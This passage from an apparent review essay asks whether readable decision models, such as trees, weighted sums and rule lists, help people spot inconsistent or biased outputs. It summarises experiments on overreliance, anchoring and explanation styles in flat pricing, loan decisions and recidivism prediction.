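A weighted sum needs no comparison of pairs. Suppose another system gives each patient one point per year of waiting, adds 2 points for being under 50 and subtracts 3 for heavy drinking. It gives high priority to anyone with at least 4 points. The 49-year-old scores $6 + 2 - 3 = 5$ and gets high priority, while the 51-year-old scores $6 - 3 = 3$ and gets low priority.

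These two patients again get opposite answers, this time in the younger one's favour. A reader can see the cause at once, because age has a weight of 2 and should have a weight of zero. For every patient, being under 50 counts as much as two years of waiting. There is one weight to check per feature, so a model with 20 features takes 20 checks.

The weight alone doesn't show how many verdicts it changes. Age changes the verdict only for patients whose other points total at least 2 but less than 4. A heavy drinker who has waited ten years has 7 points before age is counted, and so gets high priority at either 49 or 51. If the hospital ranks patients by score instead of using a cut-off, the 2 points can move a younger patient above an older one who would otherwise be less than 2 points ahead.

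Programs can check weighted sums too. John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, call a model biased if it treats two similar valid inputs differently. They built a checker for weighted sums that is sound but not complete, which means that a model that passes is unbiased in this sense, but an unbiased model may fail.

### Circles and exceptions

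Giving each option one score also rules out circular preferences. If patient A scores higher than B, and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C.

This protection comes from scoring each patient separately, not from readability. A neural network that gives every patient one fixed number also has it, while a readable model that compares patients directly can lack it. For example, a rule with a single test could give the kidney to the younger patient if the two patients' waiting times differ by no more than a year, and otherwise to the one who has waited longer.

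| Patient | Age | Years waited |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5.0 |
| B | 50 | 5.6 |
| C | 60 | 6.2 |

Suppose a rule favours the younger person when two people's waits are close, and otherwise favours the one who has waited longer. A beats B because their waits are close and A is younger, and B beats C for the same reason. But C has waited 1.2 years longer than A, so C beats A. The rule takes a few seconds to understand, and many people would find it reasonable, yet it can't rank the three because its choices form a cycle.

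A plain weighted sum must count a feature the same for everyone, so no set of weights can reproduce the kidney tree. Let $u$, $d$ and $w$ be the weights for being under 50, drinking heavily and having waited over five years, and let $T$ be the score needed for high priority. Four of the tree's verdicts require the following.

| Patient | Tree's verdict | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 49, not a heavy drinker, short wait | High | $u \ge T$ |
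| 51, heavy drinker, long wait | High | $d + w \ge T$ |
| 49, heavy drinker, long wait | Low | $u + d + w < T$ |
| 51, not a heavy drinker, short wait | Low | $0 < T$ |

Adding the requirements for the two "high" patients gives $u + d + w \ge 2T$, but adding those for the two "low" patients gives $u + d + w < 2T$, so the requirements cannot all be met.

The restriction would have prevented a fault in this case, but many sensible moral rules have conditions attached. For example, a long wait should count in a patient's favour only if the kidney is compatible with their blood group. In a plain sum, a long enough wait can outweigh the fact that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Designers can add a separate weight for a combination of features, such as being a heavy drinker and under 50. But readers then have to combine several weights to work out how drinking affects a patient's score,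 so the model loses some of its simplicity.

### How well people understand weights

A person may see a weight and still misjudge its effect. Logistic regression, one of the most common kinds of weighted sum, turns the total into a probability using the S-shaped function $\sigma$ that Huang also used. Raising a feature with weight $\beta$ by one unit then multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta}$, where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

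*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with two people, Alice and Bob, whose risks of a bad outcome are 10% and 25%. The model counts a risk of 50% or more as high. One feature has a weight of 1.61, so each extra unit multiplies the odds by 5. With one more unit, Alice's odds rise from 0.11 to 0.56, a probability of about 36%. Bob's risk rises to about 63%, so he becomes high-risk and Alice does not. The same weight adds 26 percentage points to Alice's risk and 38 to Bob's.

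To see how well people cope with this, Dervovic and colleagues surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JP Morgan, and analysed the answers of 36. Each participant saw pairs of small models with two features, one logistic and the other linearised. The linearised model replaces the middle of the S-curve with a straight line, so a weight adds the same amount to everyone's probability until that probability reaches 0 or 1. In the example, that amount is 31 percentage points for both Alice and Bob.

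After three practice examples, participants worked through six scenarios in which one feature changed. They had to say whether each model's output would rise or fall, then choose the approximate size of the change from four options or answer "don't know".

Most participants got the direction right for both kinds of model, since the sign of a weight shows it. The size was much harder to work out. For logistic models, the most common response was "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and few answers were correct. For the linearised versions, most answers were correct, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates was 23 to 50 percentage points. The participants hardly noticed this improvement. When Dervovic and colleagues asked which kind of model was easier to use, the most common answer was neither.

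The participants didn't know that one model in each pair was logistic. Someone who knew that could look up the formula and calculate the answer, so the study mainly tests what people can work out from the weights alone. The scenarios had no moral content, but the arithmetic would be the same if the output were a probability of deserving blame.

Auditors can easily spot an irrelevant feature with a non-zero weight in a logistic model, but they are much less likely to work out how strongly it affects the prediction for a particular person. They could find a small bias against older patients without knowing whether it changes a patient's probability by one percentage point or by twenty.

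### Rule lists and curves

A rule in a rule list is hard to interpret on its own, because it covers only the cases that earlier rules left over. The kidney tree can be written as a list of four rules, applied in order. Heavy drinkers under 50 get low priority, other patients under 50 get high priority, patients who have waited more than five years get high priority, and everyone else gets low priority. Read alone, the third rule seems to help anyone with a long wait. But it doesn't apply to the 49-year-old, because the first rule already gives that patient low priority. In a list of 50 rules, the last one may apply to hardly anybody. An auditor who wants to know what a rule does must read all the rules above it.

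An additive model replaces each weight with a curve, so that the score is $s = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. A reader can see whether the curve for age is flat, meaning that age has no effect, or jumps at 50. Like a plain weighted sum, an additive model cannot make drinking matter only for younger patients. If the model outputs a probability through the S-curve, its readers face the same problem as Alice and Bob, although Dervovic and colleagues did not test people on curved features.

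### Cut-offs and stand-ins

Removing age from the kidney tree would leave other sharp divisions. A patient who has waited five years and a day would still get high priority, while one a day short of five years would get low priority. A longer wait is morally relevant, but a difference of two days hardly seems enough to decide who gets a kidney.

Zhao and colleagues point out that if an auditor ignores small differences in numerical features, every model that sets a cut-off on such a feature must contain violating pairs. To keep these pairs from dominating the results, an auditor can count only those where the model was confident about at least one of the two cases. This would not help with the kidney tree, which gives no measure of confidence. The auditor has to decide whether a cut-off at five years is an acceptable convention or an injustice, and the answer may depend on whether the model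 is allocating kidneys or parking permits.

More seriously, a permitted feature can stand in for a forbidden one. If the designers replaced "under 50" with "not yet retired", the tree would still divide patients largely by age. But age would no longer be an input, so a search for pairs that differ only in age would find nothing. If the auditor suspected that retirement was standing in for age, she could forbid its use too. She would need data about real patients to know how closely the two are related, because the tree doesn't contain that information.

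Reading the names of a model's inputs is therefore only a start. In *Governance by Evidence*, Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) used a language model, with human checks on samples, to collect the inputs that 596 papers on decision trees named in their abstracts. They sorted 1,749 inputs by type of data, including 278 health, 86 demographic and 32 location inputs. An auditor with such a list could see that a model uses people's location, but not whether dividing people by location also divides them by ethnicity or income.

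## Do people catch more mistakes when they can see how the model works?

Transparency might help reviewers as well as auditors, because someone who can see how a model reached an answer should be able to notice when the answer makes no sense.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see how a model works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants priced flats rather than making moral judgements, but the experiments isolate the effect of transparency well. The amount of the model participants could see varied, while everyone saw the same flats and almost always the same predicted prices.

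### A flat with three bathrooms

The participants were members of the public in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They estimated what flats in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a weighted sum based on real sales. The simpler version of the model used only bathrooms and floor area:

$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

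The other version used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the weights (a clear model), while others saw only which features the model used (a black box). Experiment 1 therefore had four groups with a model and a fifth that priced the flats without one.

Participants practised on ten flats, learning their true prices, and then went through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own price. The first ten of these flats were ordinary, and the last two were chosen to test whether participants would notice the model's mistakes.

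The more extreme trap was a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, rounded to $1.5 million for participants. With one bathroom the price would be $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that few buyers would want in a flat that small. The researchers invented this flat, so it has no true price. The other trap was a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, which sold for $649,000 but which the formula values at $1,190,000.

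People who saw a clear model stayed closer to the model's $1.5 million prediction than people who saw a black box ($F(1,994) = 8.81$, $p = 0.003$). The researchers had expected the clear models to help, and seeing that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom does give people the information they need to spot the problem. $F$ compares the difference between groups with the variation within them, and $p$ is the probability of a difference at least this large if transparency had no effect.

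These people understood the model. Those who saw the clear two-feature version were the best at guessing its predictions, which made it the most simulatable of the four by the usual measure. They also gave prices closest to the model's mistaken one, averaging $1.48 million.

Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with new participants and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people. The result was the same but stronger. Experiment 3 asked people to price all twelve flats before they saw any model, then let them revise their estimates. This time, clear models and black boxes did not differ significantly on either trap.

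Experiment 4 used only the two-feature model and dropped the step in which people guessed its prediction. It also added a second trap, a flat with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red warning above each trap that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take this into account. Without the warning, people with the clear model again stayed closer to its mistakes. With the warning, people corrected the prices more whether or not their model was clear, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

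| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Clear model compared with black box, 726-square-foot flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Closer to the mistake ($p = 0.003$) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Closer to the mistake ($p < 0.001$) |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimates first | No significant difference ($p = 0.85$) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing step | Closer to the mistake ($p < 0.001$) |
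| 4, warning | 403 | No guessing step | No significant difference ($p = 0.996$) |

### How much difference it made

The effect is fairly small. The paper's statistical tables imply that people with a clear model stayed about $37,000 closer, on average, to the model's price of $1.5 million than people with a black box did, a difference of 2.5% of that price. In experiment 2, the difference was about $7,000 on a flat priced at $150,000, or 4.5%.

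Using a model at all also made the mistake harder to avoid. In experiment 1, all four groups with a model priced both trap flats higher than the group without one did. On the real trap flat, people with a model were more accurate than the model but less accurate than people who had never seen it.

On the ten ordinary flats, people with a model did better than people without one, and would have done better still by copying its predictions. Clear models could therefore have been useful if they had led people to follow good predictions. But people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, contrary to what Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected.

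The results are less uniform than that comparison suggests. Experiment 3 measured how far people moved towards the model after seeing its prediction, with a quantity called weight of advice:

$$W = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one and $m$ is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.25 million has a weight of 0.5. The average was 0.64 for both clear models and 0.55 for the two-feature black box. Across all four groups, the paper's appendix shows a significant effect of visible weights ($p = 0.001$), which is a point in favour of transparency. But in experiment 1 people departed from the clear models slightly more on ordinary flats, so it would be unwise to rely on either result.

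### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two reasons why people found it harder to catch the model's mistakes when they could see how it worked. One is information overload. People who also have the model's weights to look at may be less likely to notice that a small flat has three bathrooms.

The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In experiments 1 and 2, people's guesses at the model's prediction were still on the screen when they gave their own price. Those who could see the weights guessed high, because they could work out that the model would predict a high price. People with a black box apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would adjust for the flat's odd layout, so they guessed lower, which gave them a better anchor for their own price.

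Experiment 3 fits both explanations. People had to study each flat before any weights appeared, and the number they saw when making their final estimate was their own, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

Experiment 4 better separates the two explanations, anchoring on a guess and overlooking the bathrooms. There was no guess to anchor on, yet people with the clear model still stayed closer to its mistakes, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The warning then removed the difference, as one would expect if people had overlooked the bathrooms.

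This is weaker evidence for overload in particular, because a warning that points to the bathrooms should help no matter why people hadn't thought about them. For example, the formula may have made the high price seem justified by showing where it came from. The researchers recorded people's answers but not how they reached them, so they can't rule this out.

Overload alone also doesn't explain experiment 1 well. Users of the clear two-feature model stayed closest to the wrong price, but the clear eight-feature model had the most crowded display, so its users should have been the most likely to miss the problem. Anchoring could explain this result, since the two-feature users were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Probably both causes contributed to the results of the first two experiments, and only one of them, or something similar, to those of the fourth.

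The researchers suggest three changes to how reviewers see models: warning them about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until somebody asks for them. Experiment 4 tested the warnings directly. The results of Experiment 3 are encouraging for asking reviewers to estimate first, although it changed other parts of the procedure too. None of the experiments tested hiding the weights.

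### The researchers as auditors

The paper describes limits to its findings. The participants were lay people, the models were all linear regressions (weighted sums fitted to data), and the only task was pricing flats. Experts might behave differently, as might people using decision trees or rule lists. The features could also have confused people. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight, which makes statistical sense alongside the other features but looks like an error.

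"Detecting and correcting" a mistake also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. People only had to give a price further from the model's, and didn't need to know what went wrong. The experiments therefore measured detection and correction of an output together, and did not measure diagnosis.

The researchers write that access to the model's weights helped them construct some of the unusual flats, because they could easily see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. The weights helped them find weaknesses in the model as a whole, even though reviewers who saw the weights were slightly worse at catching the mistake.

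A tester without access to the weights could also have found this mistake by asking for the price of the same flat with one, two and three bathrooms, but only if she had thought to vary the number of bathrooms.

### One model, two displays

A careful test of overreliance has to account for what people believed before they saw the model's answer. A participant who already believed that a flat was worth $1.5 million would have no reason to disagree with a model that gave the same figure, so her agreement would not be overreliance. Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024), in *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, accounted for prior beliefs when they compared decisions made with a black box and with readable models. They also defined how much reliance would be rational given the available information, so that they could measure any excess.

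The researchers found that readable models can lead to overreliance, and that the amount varies between models they would consider equally readable. They concluded that transparency is not enough to produce appropriate reliance and is "currently counterproductive". This study used a stricter measure than the experiments on pricing flats, and its findings support theirs.

The same three researchers also compared two ways of writing a single model. As an invented example, suppose a system blames anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: they broke a promise, they caused harm, and they concealed what they did. This model can be written as a score, with one point for each condition and blame at two points or more. It can also be written as logical rules, which assign blame if the person broke a promise and caused harm, broke a promise and concealed what they did, or caused harm and concealed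 what they did. Both versions give the same verdict in every case.

In Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman's *What do we even know about interpretability?*, people relied more on the score than on the rules, and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers gave the score non-integer weights, which made it look more complicated, people behaved much as they did with the rules. In the invented example, weights of 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9 with a threshold of 1.9 would give the same verdicts as before but make the arithmetic more awkward.

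A score with small whole numbers is easy to add up, and that ease may encourage people to accept the total. If so, making a model pleasant to read could make reviewers less likely to question it, and results for one readable format would be limited evidence about others. The flat-pricing studies used only weighted sums, so their results may not hold for rule lists.

### Rejecting good advice

Readable models can also lead people to override outputs they should accept. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large multinational fashion company, where employees decided how many products to send to each shop. The experiment compared a readable model with an unreadable one that performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain,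 they accepted more recommendations from the unreadable model and made better decisions with it.

To find out why, the researchers conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They describe "overconfident troubleshooting", in which people reject a readable model's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the model. The survey at JP Morgan shows how this could happen, since even AI practitioners often couldn't tell from a weight how much it would change a prediction.

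The interviews also suggested that employees might accept an unreadable model more readily when colleagues they respected had helped to develop and test it. Some of the unreadable model's advantage may therefore have come from this endorsement, and a readable model with the same endorsement might have done as well.

Overconfident corrections could make moral judgements inconsistent. Suppose a readable system gives the same penalty to two employees who broke the same rule and apologised. A manager reviews one case, decides that the system gives too little weight to apologies, and reduces that employee's penalty. If nobody reviews the other case, the final decisions are inconsistent although the system's outputs were not. The manager may be right about apologies, but then the weight needs to change for everyone.

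### What makes rules hard to use

Some transparent models take much more effort to understand than others. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* using decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. They invented aliens with preferences about food or treatments for illness, so that participants couldn't draw on prior knowledge. One rule might be that if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, the alien wants dairy products.

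Of 900 recruits, 367 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis. The researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often the same condition appeared, and the number of new concepts. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. The rules can either name and define it once or spell it out each time.

| Added complexity | Extra time per question |
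|---|---|
| One more line of rules | About 1 second |
| One more item in each rule's outcome | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant |

People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined a concept separately than when the rules spelled it out in place. This surprised the researchers, because breaking up a complicated rule might be expected to make it easier to follow. They suggest the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

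None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so the added difficulty made people slower rather than less accurate. A reviewer with many cases to clear may not have that extra time. The participants were also a selected group, because the analysis left out more than half of the recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions.

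Moral rules rely heavily on defined concepts. A content policy might define "harassment", "public figure" and "consent", and use all three in one rule. This evidence suggests that definitions slow readers more than length does, so a short policy with many definitions could take longer to apply than a longer one in plain terms. But most people already have some idea of what consent means, which could make the concept easier to use or lead them to ignore the policy's definition.

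### Evidence in favour of transparency

Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) found that a simpler format can help. In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, 186 people played soldiers at a checkpoint and decided in real time whether approaching vehicles were hostile. Each person learned one of three models: a short tree, a complete tree or a table. All three gave the same answers.

The first question in the short tree is whether the vehicle has more than one occupant. If it does, it can pass. If not, the next question is whether it is slowing down. If it isn't, it is classed as hostile. If it is, the last question is whether there are other signs of a threat. The complete tree has all three questions on every path, and the table lists all eight combinations of answers.

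| | Short tree | Complete tree | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average errors in applying the model | 10.1% | 12.6% | 13.1% |
| Average score for recalling it later | 98.0% | 91.0% | 82.3% |
| People who recalled it perfectly | 93.5% | 79.0% | 48.4% |

People also needed slightly fewer trials to learn the short tree. The abstract calls all the effects large, but in the paper's tables they range from small to medium-large. The clearest advantage is in memory. Fewer than half of those who learned the table could later reproduce it without error.

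The task had moral weight because classifying a vehicle as hostile meant using lethal force, but the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the model. Someone who applied the tree perfectly would let through every vehicle with a passenger, even one that was speeding towards the checkpoint and that intelligence reports had named as a threat. A person who objected and stopped the vehicle would have been marked wrong. The experiment shows that people can learn and use a short tree more easily, which helps anyone who has to check one, but it did not test whether they would notice a bad rule. It also did not include a black-box model for comparison.

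Research on explanations also offers evidence for transparency, and adding explanations to a complex system is easier than building a readable model. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that in earlier studies people relied on wrong answers as much with explanations as without them. But they argue that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and show that explanations do reduce overreliance in some situations. If they are right, a reader of a clear model who misses the third bathroom may have decided that checking isn't worth the effort, rather than been overwhelmed, and better incentives or an easier check could change her mind.

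Some explanations do not help people catch mistakes. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an AI system, and explanations in words led them to rely on it too much. Technical training does not provide much protection either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, as finding that data scientists over-trusted and misused two interpretability tools, one of which builds additive models.

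The experiments may exaggerate the problem. Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that such studies usually put people through long series of decisions, which may make them complacent. In the first flat-pricing experiment, participants had already seen 20 flats when the first trap appeared. A surgeon who consults a system twice a week might read its output more carefully, but a content moderator who sees hundreds of posts a day is in much the same position as the participants.

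### Mistakes that only show up in pairs

Overload and anchoring concern attention and judgement in general, so they could also affect people who review moral verdicts. But anchoring may work differently when a reviewer must choose between "blame" and "no blame", because there is no middle option, whereas people estimating a flat's price can move part of the way towards $1.5 million. Reviewing scores or degrees of blame is more like estimating a price.

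A more important difference is that researchers can compare a model's estimate of a flat's price with what the flat sold for. Even the invented flat was so odd that they could be confident the model had overpriced it. When people dispute a moral verdict, there is no known answer to compare it with, so departing from the system's answer may be an improvement or a new mistake. Experiments that score people by their distance from a known answer therefore can't be copied directly.

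The trap flat also looks wrong by itself, but the 49-year-old heavy drinker in the kidney tree does not, so a warning about unusual cases would never appear for that patient. A more useful warning would also show the reviewer the 51-year-old with the same history. If the model has a fixed list of features, the search programs that compare leaves could find this second patient automatically.

Asking reviewers for their own judgement first might keep them from anchoring on the system's verdict, but it would not give them the missing comparison. A doctor who would also have given the 49-year-old low priority will agree with the tree's verdict.

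Researchers could test this without deciding which verdict is right. They could show reviewers both cases in a matched pair, separated by other cases, with the model's workings either visible or hidden, and count how many reviewers accept both verdicts. They would also need to ask those reviewers why, because some may see a relevant difference between the two cases.

Lage and colleagues came closest to this with the aliens. In one type of question, they changed a single fact about a case and asked whether the model's answer would change, which is the comparison a matched pair requires. Although people could see the complete rules, they were less accurate on these questions than when they only had to work out the model's answer. Their odds of being right were 31% to 82% lower across all six versions of the experiment. They also took 9 to 21 seconds longer.

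## Do people notice unfair or morally wrong outputs more often when they see the reasons?

No published experiment appears to have tested this question in the most direct way, which would be to randomly give people either a readable moral model or an opaque one with the same outputs and ask them to find the inconsistent judgements. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on loans, bail, hiring and moral dilemmas. Most of these measured something other than whether people noticed bad outputs, such as how fair they thought a decision was, whether they complained about it, or whether they agreed with it.

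These measures can mislead, because someone who calls every decision unfair will object to all the discriminatory ones without having noticed any discrimination. To learn whether an explanation helps people notice a fault, researchers have to compare reactions to a faulty decision with reactions to a similar decision without the fault, and see whether the explanation increases the difference.

### A refused loan

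In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, John-Mathews (2021) studied this question with 800 members of a consumer panel. He asked them to imagine that they had applied to a bank for a €1,500 loan over 26 months and that an algorithm had refused them. The applicant's details came from a real credit database. They belonged to a woman whom his own model refused but would have accepted if she had been a man. Half the participants read that the algorithm used seven facts about them, including "Gender: Female". For the other half, the algorithm didn't use gender and the description didn't mention it.

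Each half contained four groups of 100. The first group got no explanation. The second got a weighted sum, shown as a list of points for each fact, with more than 210 points needed for the loan. The third got a post hoc explanation of a neural network, shown as a bar chart of Shapley values, which divide responsibility for a model's output among its inputs. The fourth got a counterfactual explanation, which names changes that would have reversed the decision. In this case, they would have got the loan if they had asked to borrow €3,000 to €4,000, or to borrow for less than 12 months.

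John-Mathews uses the term "denunciatory power" for an explanation's capacity to reveal an unethical decision. He measured it by asking participants how fair the decision was, how much they trusted it and whether they wanted to contest it. He also invited them to comment and counted the critical comments.

| Explanation | Critical comments, gender used | Critical comments, gender not used | Gap in percentage points |
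|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | about 51% | about 4 |
| Points | 51% | 35% | 16 |
| Shapley chart | 55% | 44% | 11 |
| Counterfactual | 38% | 39% | −1 |

John-Mathews concludes that only the Shapley chart had significant denunciatory power. People who saw it rated the gender-based refusal as less fair and less trustworthy than the other refusal, while the points made no significant difference to either rating. In the comments, however, the gap was significant with the points (16 percentage points, $p = 0.02$) but not with the chart (11 percentage points).

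He doesn't report the 51% in the top row. It is calculated from the overall rate of critical comments, 46%, and rounding could move it by about four percentage points either way. The top row shows how people responded without any explanation. When the algorithm used gender, neither the points nor the chart drew more criticism than no explanation. The points seem instead to have reduced criticism of the refusal that ignored gender. That would still improve detection, since complaints would be more selective. But with groups of 100, the difference between a gap of 16 percentage points and a gap of 4 is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

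The points system was also a poor example of a readable model. It gave men 39 points and women 37, and listed the applicant's total as 201. If the appendix shows what participants saw, that total left out the points for gender. The applicant's seven entries add up to $44 + 9 + 35 + 41 + 37 + 44 + 33 = 243$, which is enough for the loan. A careful reader would have had good reason to complain about the arithmetic. But the display gave little reason to complain about sexism, because even with a total of 201, two more points would have made no difference, so it did not show that gender had decided the case.

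The comments also don't show what people noticed. A participant who wrote that the repayments were well within her income counted as critical, just like one who objected to the use of gender. The experiment measures how people received the decision, which is only indirect evidence of whether they noticed unfairness.

### Who objects, and which explanations survive

John-Mathews also compared groups of participants, combining the results for the points and the chart. Among women, 49% of comments were critical when the algorithm used gender and 34% when it didn't. Among men, the figures were 56% and 46%. They were 62% and 46% among people with higher education, and 40% and 31% among people without it.

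He infers that denunciatory power depends on the audience, because the gaps are statistically significant for women and graduates but not for men and people without higher education. This goes too far, because the gaps are similar in size, at 15 points for women and 10 for men, and 16 for graduates and 9 for non-graduates. The kind of criticism differed more clearly by education. Among people without higher education, 43% of the criticisms rejected the algorithm in general terms, for example by calling it arbitrary, compared with 17% among graduates. The rest challenged how the algorithm had reached its decision. These included complaints about sexism, so he suggests that education may help people put such complaints into words, whether or not it makes them more sensitive to sexism.

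According to John-Mathews, designers increasingly test several explanations on users and keep the one that does best on goals such as trust and satisfaction. After the gender-based refusal, only the counterfactual explanation significantly reduced critical comments, from 55% to 38%, and it was also the one that revealed nothing about gender. A bank, which would presumably like fewer complaints, could therefore end up with the least revealing explanation without intending to hide discrimination. John-Mathews concludes that such tools "can give the illusion of being sensitive to ethical incidents".

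He suggests two possible solutions. Regulators could define interpretability without referring to users' reactions and leave the checking to experts and auditors. Or designers could stage unethical decisions, as he did, and test whether many different kinds of people notice them.

The mechanism is plausible, but no company chose an explanation in the experiment. The counterfactual explanation also couldn't reveal gender bias, because it covered only things an applicant can change. Participants therefore read the same explanation whether or not the algorithm used gender. A counterfactual about gender would have shown them that a man with the same details would have got the loan.

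### What would have changed the answer

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested explanations of that sort. They trained a logistic regression on records of criminal defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. For 23 defendants in the test data, changing only the defendant's race changed the prediction. Each of the 23 forms a matched pair with an imaginary defendant who differs only in race.

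The participants were 160 online workers, who each judged six defendants, two of them from the race-dependent cases. For each defendant, they made their own prediction, saw the model's prediction with an explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made its prediction fairly. Each person saw one of four styles of explanation.

| Style | What the reader saw | Scope |
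|---|---|---|
| Influence | The weight of every feature, as rows of plus and minus signs | Whole model |
| Demographic | For each feature, how often past defendants who shared it had the predicted outcome | Whole model |
| Sensitivity | Changes to this defendant's features that would reverse the prediction | One case |
| Case-based | How often past defendants with identical features had the predicted outcome | One case |

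People rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair than the others. This gap was wider with the two explanation styles that cover a single case than with those that cover the whole model. The difference was clearest between the sensitivity and influence styles ($p = 0.02$) and weaker between the other pairs of single-case and whole-model styles.

Of the four styles, the influence style is closest to reading a transparent model. It shows that race has a weight, but the reader must work out whether that weight is enough to change the prediction for a particular defendant. Many of the AI practitioners at JP Morgan failed at this kind of calculation. The sensitivity style gives the answer directly, for example that a defendant called Nolan would have got the opposite prediction if he had been white. A program can also generate this kind of statement for a black-box model.

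A lower rating doesn't always mean that someone noticed the role of race. All 23 defendants were close calls, with an average model confidence of 52%. A reader of the case-based style might see that barely half of the identical past defendants had reoffended and object to the weak evidence, as one participant did. Since every participant got some explanation, the experiment can't show whether explanations work better than no explanation.

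To study unfairness in the whole model, Dodge and colleagues trained a second version on data processed to reduce racial bias, which changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. People rated this version as fairer, so they noticed some of the difference between the models. The paper doesn't identify any explanation style as best at exposing that difference. The researchers suggest that people use whole-model explanations to evaluate a model and single-case explanations to examine its decisions. But whole-model explanations also raised perceived fairness among people who already trusted machine learning, which could be a drawback if the model is biased.

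People's prior views on race also made a large difference. About a third of participants considered race a fair or neutral factor in predicting crime, and they did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. In the first analysis, the sensitivity style was not especially good at exposing the original model's bias ($p = 0.66$). The effect became significant only when the researchers accounted for these views ($p = 0.03$), after trying several versions of the analysis, so it needs confirmation. This problem is likely to be worse for moral models. An explanation can show people that a feature changed the verdict, but they will see an inconsistency only if they think the feature shouldn't matter.

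### Noticing the bias and following it

Perceiving unfairness does not necessarily lead people to make fairer decisions. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) measured both in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, and their experiment probably comes closest to the missing direct test. They used logistic regression to predict whether people would repay small loans on time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw how much each feature had contributed to it. These contributions came straight from the model's own weights, so the experiment compared the same readable model with its workings visible and hidden.

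The researchers deliberately biased the model against women. Some of the 350 participants worked with a version that used the applicant's gender, and others with a version that used the applicant's university, which stood in for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. In the first round, each participant judged ten applicants. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, so it accepted women at two-thirds the rate of men. The table shows the changes associated with seeing the model's workings.

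| Measure | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that the AI was fair across genders | −0.89 | +0.11, not significant |
| Share of people citing unfairness as a reason to disagree with the AI | +33 points | −3 points, not significant |
| Women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men accepted | −4 points, not significant | No change |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | −0.13 | −0.10 |

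When the model used gender openly, seeing its workings made people much more likely to call it unfair, but they also accepted fewer women. When the model used university instead, seeing its workings did not make people more aware of the bias, and their decisions again became less equal. As in the flat-pricing experiments, people's decisions were closer to the model's when they could see its workings. With or without an explanation, participants' decisions were still fairer than the model's own.

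Participants' written reasons suggest how the applicant's university misled them. Without explanations, some relied on their own idea of a college's quality. With explanations, some adopted the model's judgement and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The university stood in for gender, much as "not yet retired" could stand in for an age limit in the kidney tree. Participants could see that the university counted against an applicant, but they could recognise the bias only if they knew which colleges were for women.

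Part of the fall in women's acceptance may come from the scoring, because Goyal and colleagues counted "neutral" on a five-point scale as agreement with the model. Many people who saw that the model used gender wrote that they were trying to ignore it, and those who mentioned gender when judging a woman tended to answer "complete" or "neutral". If the model had predicted that a woman would pay late, a person who answered "neutral" in protest counted as accepting the prediction.

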